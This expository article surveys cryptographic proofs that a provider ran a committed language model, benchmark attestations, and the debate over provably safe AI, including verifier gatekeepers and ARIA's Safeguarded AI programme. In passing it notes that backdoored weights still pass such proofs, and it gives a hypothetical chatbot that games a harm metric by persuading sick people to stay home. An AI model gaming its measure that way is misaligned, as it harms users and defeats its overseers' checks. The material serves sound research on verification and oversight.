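By default, FlashProve proves only the token that follows each text, while Sable proves every token of the reply, the random draws and the decision to stop. Proving with Sable takes about 50 times as long as running the model and costs 6.4 cents for 4,096 tokens. The proof is about 135 megabytes and takes 19 seconds to check on one processor core.

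By Solberg's account, the 803 seconds cover 2,048 tokens together, and zkLLM commits to a model only once, in 986 seconds. *DiFR* (2025) repeats an older, much higher estimate that multiplies both times by the number of tokens, giving 18 days to prove a reply of 2,000 tokens after 23 days of computing commitments. The published time may be hard to match, though. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) reran zkLLM's public code on a different version of the same card and estimated 25.5 minutes for 32 layers.

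### The model in the proof and the model in use

These systems avoid floating-point numbers because proving each rounding step takes a lot of computation. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) estimates that proving one block of a 14-billion-parameter model for one token would take 33.87 hours in floating point, compared with 95 seconds in whole numbers.

The provider's proof therefore covers a whole-number version of the model, which doesn't always agree with the original. In Solberg's tests on Qwen2.5-32B, the two versions gave the highest probability to the same token at 86.3% of positions. The proof applies to a customer's reply only if the provider uses the whole-number version to generate it, as Solberg intends.

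Song's sampled checks instead apply to the floating-point model itself, which is closer to how providers work, but the guarantee is looser. A provider could cheat by wiping the earlier part of the text from the upper layers. Song estimates that this could save about 70% of the computation spent on the prompt, while only about 4% of the work would count as faulty. Song excludes such cheats from the guarantee as too contrived to be likely.

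For anyone who has the weights, fingerprints require much less computation than a cryptographic proof. In *TOPLOC* (2025), the provider stores a compact summary of the model's internal activity, and a checker runs the same model on the text and compares its activity with the summary. The summary takes 258 bytes per 32 tokens, or about 8 kilobytes for a reply of 1,000 tokens. In tests, the method detected every change of model, prompt or precision with no false alarms, and checking was faster than generating the reply. A match is strong evidence against the kinds of substitution tested, but a cryptographic proof also covers substitutions that nobody has thought of. Customers of a company that keeps its weights secret cannot use the method themselves.

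### Proving a benchmark score

*Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) extends these proofs from single replies to test results. A zkSNARK is a short zero-knowledge proof that anyone can check without exchanging messages with the prover. The developer runs a committed model on a public dataset, proves that the model produced each output, and packages the proofs into an attestation that the model reached a stated accuracy or fairness score. A customer can then check that a later reply came from a model with the same commitment.

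At Sable's speed, a benchmark of 1,000 questions with 4,096 tokens each would take one graphics processor about 26 hours and cost about \$64. If the questions are public, the developer may have trained the model on them, and the attestation would still be valid. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) describes proofs for tests that an auditor chooses, on a model the developer has already committed to. For 512 tokens, these proofs took from 15.7 seconds for a model with 125 million parameters to 130.6 seconds for one with 13 billion.

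None of these proofs shows that the model's output was good. If the committed weights contained a hidden backdoor, the proof would still verify, because running the backdoor is part of the correct computation.

A customer could learn more if someone had also verified a property of the same committed model. If that model used only whole numbers, both proofs could refer to exactly the same function, with no rounding differences between the verified model and the one in use. The obstacle is size, because deterministic robustness proofs for language transformers still cover only classifiers thousands of times smaller than the models Sable handles.

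## The dispute over proving advanced models safe

The proofs described so far concern small models, short replies or narrow rules. Some researchers want a much broader proof, that an AI system more capable than its makers will not cause serious harm. In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) argue that such proofs are the only guaranteed way to control artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual work. They reason that no system, however intelligent, can do what is provably impossible. They conclude that a developer who wants to be sure an AGI never lies or invents a biological weapon should run only versions that provably obey those requirements.

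Tegmark and Omohundro place most of their safeguards outside the AI. In one scenario, terrorists use an AGI to design a virus, hire a laboratory to make it and spread it with drones. Under the proposal, the design software, the DNA synthesiser, the drones and even the computer chips would each work only after checking a proof of safety.

### Three parts and their levels

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues combined this proposal and several related ones into a framework with three parts. The world model is a mathematical description of how the AI's outputs affect the world. The safety specification states which effects are acceptable. The verifier produces a guarantee that the system meets the specification, provided the world model is right. The guarantee can be a proof or an upper limit on the probability of a violation.

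Most of the methods in earlier sections need no world model because they verify properties of the text itself, such as whether a reply contains an e-mail address. But whether a reply injures someone depends on who reads it and what they do next.

Dalrymple and colleagues grade the possible versions of each part by how much safety they would provide if they worked.

| Level | World model | Specification | Verifier |
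|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None, so assumptions stay hidden | None | No quantitative guarantee |
| 1 | A trained black-box simulator | People judge by intuition | Improvised tests |
| 2 | A learned source of causal models, tested against ones people made | Ordinary language, interpreted by a black-box AI | Standardised tests |
| 3 | Causal models that experts have fully audited | Hand-written, for limited properties | Test templates filled in at random |
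| 4 | Models proved to be sound simplifications of physics | Logic, with neural networks defining some terms | Automated attacks guided by outputs |
| 5 | None, because the property must hold in every possible world | AI-written parts, all audited by people | Automated attacks that also use internal states |
| 6 | | Hand-written, for comprehensive properties | A search that would eventually cover every case |
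| 7 | | Everything people might want, in every context | The same, starting where failures seem likeliest |
| 8 | | | The same, with a known limit on what remains uncovered |
| 9 | | | A sound bound on the probability of failure |
| 10 | | | The same, with a proof short enough for people to read |

They consider a verifier strong at level 8 or above. A high level on one scale doesn't make up for a low level on another. For instance, BEAVER's bounds would be at level 9, but the toxicity classifier it relies on is closer to level 2 as a specification.

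### Why check the output?

In Dalrymple and colleagues' design, the verifier must approve each of the AI's outputs before it takes effect, so nobody has to understand the AI's weights. For example, an AI might propose a plan for running a power grid over the next hour. The verifier checks the plan against a model of the grid, and if it finds no proof that the plan is safe, a simpler backup controller takes over.

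Verifying a plan is easier than verifying the weights because a plan is a single object, whereas the weights determine a response to every possible input. The AI can also find the proof, which is the hardest part. Checking a finished proof takes only a few hundred lines of code, and people can trust that code without trusting the AI. As with generated code, the verifier can reject any plan that the AI fails to prove, though it will then reject some good plans.

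The team expects a readable world model to be simpler than a readable version of the AI. The rules of chess, for example, are much simpler than a program that plays chess well.

Another option is to turn what a network has learned into an ordinary program and verify the program. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark described an automated method that produced Python code for the algorithm learned by a network trained to add numbers. His team then used the verification language Dafny to prove that the code adds any numbers correctly. The proof covers the code, not the network. Tegmark called this a toy example, and it was easy to specify because addition already has an exact definition.

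### Modelling people and bodies

Critics doubt that anyone can build an adequate world model for the dangers that matter most. Zac Hatfield-Dodds said in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that proposals involving human biology would require something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. One of the most detailed simulations of a living cell, from 2022, covered 20 minutes in the life of an artificially simplified bacterium. A human body has tens of trillions of cells, all more complicated than that bacterium.

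Even a perfect theory of physics would not be enough to prove a molecule safe, because the molecule's effect depends on the state of the particular body it enters. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest estimating that state from data. Critics add that nobody has proved that a drone will never injure anyone, although such a proof would be very valuable to its manufacturer.

One reply from Dalrymple and colleagues is that a world model can be useful without being complete, as long as the guarantee allows for its errors. If the model is wrong with probability at most $\varepsilon$ at each step, a plan proved safe for $n$ steps will be safe in reality with probability at least

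$$(1-\varepsilon)^n.$$

With $\varepsilon=0.001$, this is 90% for 100 steps but only 37% for 1,000, which favours short plans and frequent checks. But $\varepsilon$ is hard to know because it has to be estimated from observation. The guarantee therefore depends on the same kind of evidence as ordinary testing, and on the same assumption that the future will resemble the past.

To account for human behaviour, they suggest listing a range of things people might do and proving the system is safe for all of them. This could work well for a power grid, where a controller can prepare for any demand between two limits. It is harder for a conversation, because people can respond to advice in so many ways.

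They also argue that an AI can be a serious threat only if it can carry out complicated plans reliably, and that if it can, accurate models of the world must be possible. This argument is weaker. The AI's knowledge might exist only in its weights, in a form nobody can read, and they suspect that models of people may have to give up either accuracy or readability. Their final reply is that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and using a world model at least means writing them down, so that a regulator can challenge them. Being able to inspect the assumptions is a real advantage, but they could still be false.

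### Defining harm

A separate objection concerns the specification, because people disagree about what counts as harm. A developer can substitute something measurable, but an AI strongly optimized for that measure may defeat the measure's purpose. If harm were measured by hospital admissions within a week, a chatbot could improve its record by persuading sick people to stay at home. Dalrymple and colleagues discuss this problem themselves, as Goodhart's law.

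The best reply from supporters of safety proofs is that many useful specifications don't need a general definition of harm. The specification for a DNA synthesiser that provably cannot make certain pathogens needs only a list of those pathogens. For a self-driving car, engineers can define a collision even if they cannot define correct behaviour for the part that recognises pedestrians. AI can also help, for example by finding cases in which two proposed specifications conflict. Most other approaches to safety also need some formal statement of what the AI should aim for, so they face the same difficulty.

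This reply is convincing for synthesisers and cars, but accepting it means giving up much of the original goal. A synthesiser that refuses every listed pathogen may still make a new, unlisted one, so this guarantee is weaker than a proof that an AGI will never invent a biological weapon.

### What a proof takes for granted

Even a correct proof about a good model may not apply to the physical machine, because the chip may have a manufacturing fault or someone may have tampered with it. Defenders propose building equipment from simple verified components that reveal tampering, and monitoring the system for signs that the world model is wrong. The cryptographic proofs described in the previous section could also show which model ran, but not whether physical parts such as a drone's motor work.

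Dalrymple and colleagues compare AI with bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within ten years, and a better theory of engineering later reduced the failure rate to below 0.4% per decade. The comparison is a good argument for modelling, but engineers lowered the rate with estimates and safety margins, and never proved that a particular bridge would stand.

Part of the dispute is therefore about the word "guarantee". Critics generally accept that formal models can produce useful estimates of risk. Dalrymple and colleagues also allow probabilistic bounds, so the objection about premises weakens their case less than that of Tegmark and Omohundro, who promise certainty.

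Hatfield-Dodds also objects that verification may be uncompetitive. He welcomes using AI to write verified software but doesn't consider it a substitute for work on AI safety, because developers who built only such software would lose out to those building generally capable AI. Dalrymple and colleagues expect the cost of verification to fall over time, since developers could reuse specifications and tools for each new system. Even then, a developer would need a reason to accept the restrictions.

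### A chatbot that gives medical advice

Dalrymple and colleagues give the requirement that a chatbot never give harmful advice as an example of a difficult specification. Suppose a user asks a medical chatbot whether ibuprofen is all right for a sore back, and the chatbot is about to say yes. The user hasn't mentioned that they also take warfarin, a blood thinner. Taking the two together can cause serious bleeding.

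The world model would have to cover how the drugs interact, what the user is taking and what the user will do after reading the reply. Experts could supply and audit the information on drug interactions. Information about what the user is taking would have to come from medical records or from statistics about similar patients. No psychological theory is precise enough to model what the user will do.

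The specification cannot demand zero risk, because then no drug would ever be acceptable. Ammann, in *Safeguarded AI*, a programme thesis discussed below, suggests limiting the probability of harm relative to doing nothing. If $H$ is serious harm and $r$ is the reply, the condition would be

$$P(H\mid r)\le P(H\mid\text{no reply})+\delta.$$

Suppose that following the advice adds a 1 in 10,000 risk of serious bleeding for most users, but a 1 in 1,000 risk for the 3% of users who take blood thinners. (These figures are invented.) The average added risk is about 0.00013. If the limit is $\delta=0.0002$, the reply passes, although the added risk for users on blood thinners is five times the limit.

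A stricter specification would apply the limit to every patient who fits the conversation so far. The reply would then fail the specification, and the chatbot would first have to ask about other medicines, as a good doctor would. But some users give false answers or take ten times the recommended dose. If the verifier has to allow for them, it can never approve a reply that names a drug. Someone has to decide which user behaviour to leave out, and no proof can show that the decision was right.

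A chatbot that refuses to answer would also satisfy both versions of the specification. Refusing to answer a person with chest pain adds no risk compared with doing nothing, so the specification would need a second condition that requires useful answers.

The verifier could easily check a formal record such as "ibuprofen, 400 mg", but chatbots write sentences, so software would have to determine whether "many people find ibuprofen helps" amounts to a recommendation. This translation from sentences into formal terms is not proved correct, and the same problem limits Amazon's policy checks. Dalrymple and colleagues consider requiring only that the chatbot never give advice it believes to be harmful, which would remove the need for such a detailed world model but bring back the problem of establishing what a model believes.

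A much narrower guarantee is within reach.

| Part | To rule out harmful advice | To rule out known drug interactions |
|---|---|---|
| World model | Bodies, drugs, and what users take and do | The patient's recorded medicines and a table of interactions |
| Specification | A limit on added risk, plus a requirement to be useful | No recommended drug interacts with a recorded one |
| Verifier | A proof about the meaning of free text | A search of the table, for replies in a fixed format |

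Pharmacy software already runs checks like those in the last column. These checks would stop the ibuprofen reply if the patient's record listed warfarin. They would miss a medicine the patient bought without a prescription, and they would not stop the chatbot from dismissing a dangerous symptom.

### When AI writes the proofs

In 2024, Dalrymple and colleagues wrote that strong guarantees for even simple properties of software required highly specialised labour, and predicted that AI could do much of it. That prediction has held up well. Much of the new work uses Lean, a programming language with a small built-in program for checking proofs. De Moura (2026), in *Lean*, reports that a general-purpose AI with no special training in proving theorems translated zlib, a library for compressing files, into Lean and proved the code correct for every possible input. Syme (2026), in *Lean Squad*,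 describes AI agents that wrote both specifications and proofs for three real codebases, with almost no human work. They produced over 1,200 theorems and found real bugs in a drone's autopilot.

Xena's *FLT* (2026), a post on a blog about formal mathematics, reported in September that an internal Anthropic model had written a complete Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 13 million lines of code. Abilities like these make a verifier that accepts only proved outputs much more practical than it was in 2024.

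Writing the right specification is still difficult. An obvious requirement for a compression program is

$$\text{decompress}(\text{compress}(x))=x\quad\text{for every file }x,$$

but a program that leaves every file unchanged meets it without saving any space. Programmers can easily notice this and add a condition about size. In a specification of harmless medical advice, such a gap would be much harder to see.

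A later post, Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), gives a mathematical example. The obvious way to state Fermat's theorem in Lean is that $a^n+b^n\ne c^n$ for all natural numbers with $n\ge3$. This is false because Lean counts zero as a natural number and $0^3+0^3=0^3$. Lean accepts the statement as well-formed, but nobody can prove it, and that failure would reveal the mistake. If a safety specification were too weak, its proof would succeed and so would not reveal the mistake.

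AI-written code also does not always state what readers expect. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers written by AI. Of the 290 theorems that came with Lean code, about 38 had code that did not state the paper's main theorem, according to Xena. OpenAI never claimed that it did. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the main statement in its code is a corollary from the paper.

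Definitions can be as hard to check as statements. The AI company Axiom recently announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem known for its very long proof. The formal statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Xena had met nobody who claimed to have checked the most complicated ones carefully. The best evidence that the definitions are right is that the proof succeeded. Mathematicians already believed the theorem, and a mistake in the definitions would probably have made the formal statement false. Nobody has a comparable reason to believe that a new AI system is safe before verifying it, so a successful proof is weaker evidence that the system's specification is right.

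Better theorem proving also may not help much with proofs about a model's weights. If the small errors that limited Gross and colleagues' compact proofs have no short explanation, even a perfect mathematician would need a very long proof.

### The Safeguarded AI programme

The largest test of these ideas is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme that the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government research funder, started in mid-2024 with Dalrymple as director. It originally aimed to show that powerful AI could be valuable in safety-critical work under mathematical guarantees, and so build agreement that such AI should be deployed only through verified "gatekeepers". In April 2025, the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025) announced that nine British teams would work on applications.

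The programme has since changed its plans twice. It first dropped its plan to fund specialised machine learning and moved the £18 million to software tools for modelling and proof. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that he now expected ordinary models to acquire many of the necessary abilities soon. ARIA then cancelled the next round of applications to physical systems and turned to cybersecurity.

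Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple as director, gives two reasons in the thesis of May 2026: AI had advanced faster than expected, and timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. According to the programme's web page, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, rapid progress had also disproved the hypothesis that high-risk AI might not become openly available. A gatekeeper protects the public much less if anyone can use an equally capable AI without one. These developments support Hatfield-Dodds's doubts about competitiveness. They are not evidence that adequate world models are impossible, because ARIA changed direction before testing that on a large scale.

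Dalrymple, now a technical adviser to the programme, once called himself "the most formal-verification of the formal-verification guys", but his priorities have changed. In January 2026 he lowered his estimate of the probability that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, even if alignment research makes no further progress, according to Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*. The Cognitive Revolution's *Alignment with Awakening*, a podcast interview from July, describes his new approach, which draws on moral realism, the view that some moral claims are objectively true.

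The application results that ARIA highlights are still preliminary. One team interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains, built mathematical models of those chains and identified promising uses. It is now developing and testing systems with industrial partners.

ARIA has also committed £22 million to eight projects that will test whether AI can help prove the security of software and hardware in everyday use. Their targets range from software that contains AI agents to code on millions of Android devices. Verified components from an earlier American military research programme withstood sustained attacks by security testers on real systems, including a manned helicopter. ARIA wants to find out whether AI can make such proofs affordable for much larger systems before its programme ends in late 2027.

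The new direction avoids having to model human bodies, but its proofs still depend on their premises. Ammann writes that as proving becomes easier, trust rests increasingly on the specifications and the assumptions around them, which people still need to understand and audit. The programme is therefore also funding tools that look for hidden assumptions and counterexamples, and research on how the people affected by a system could help decide which risks its specification should allow.
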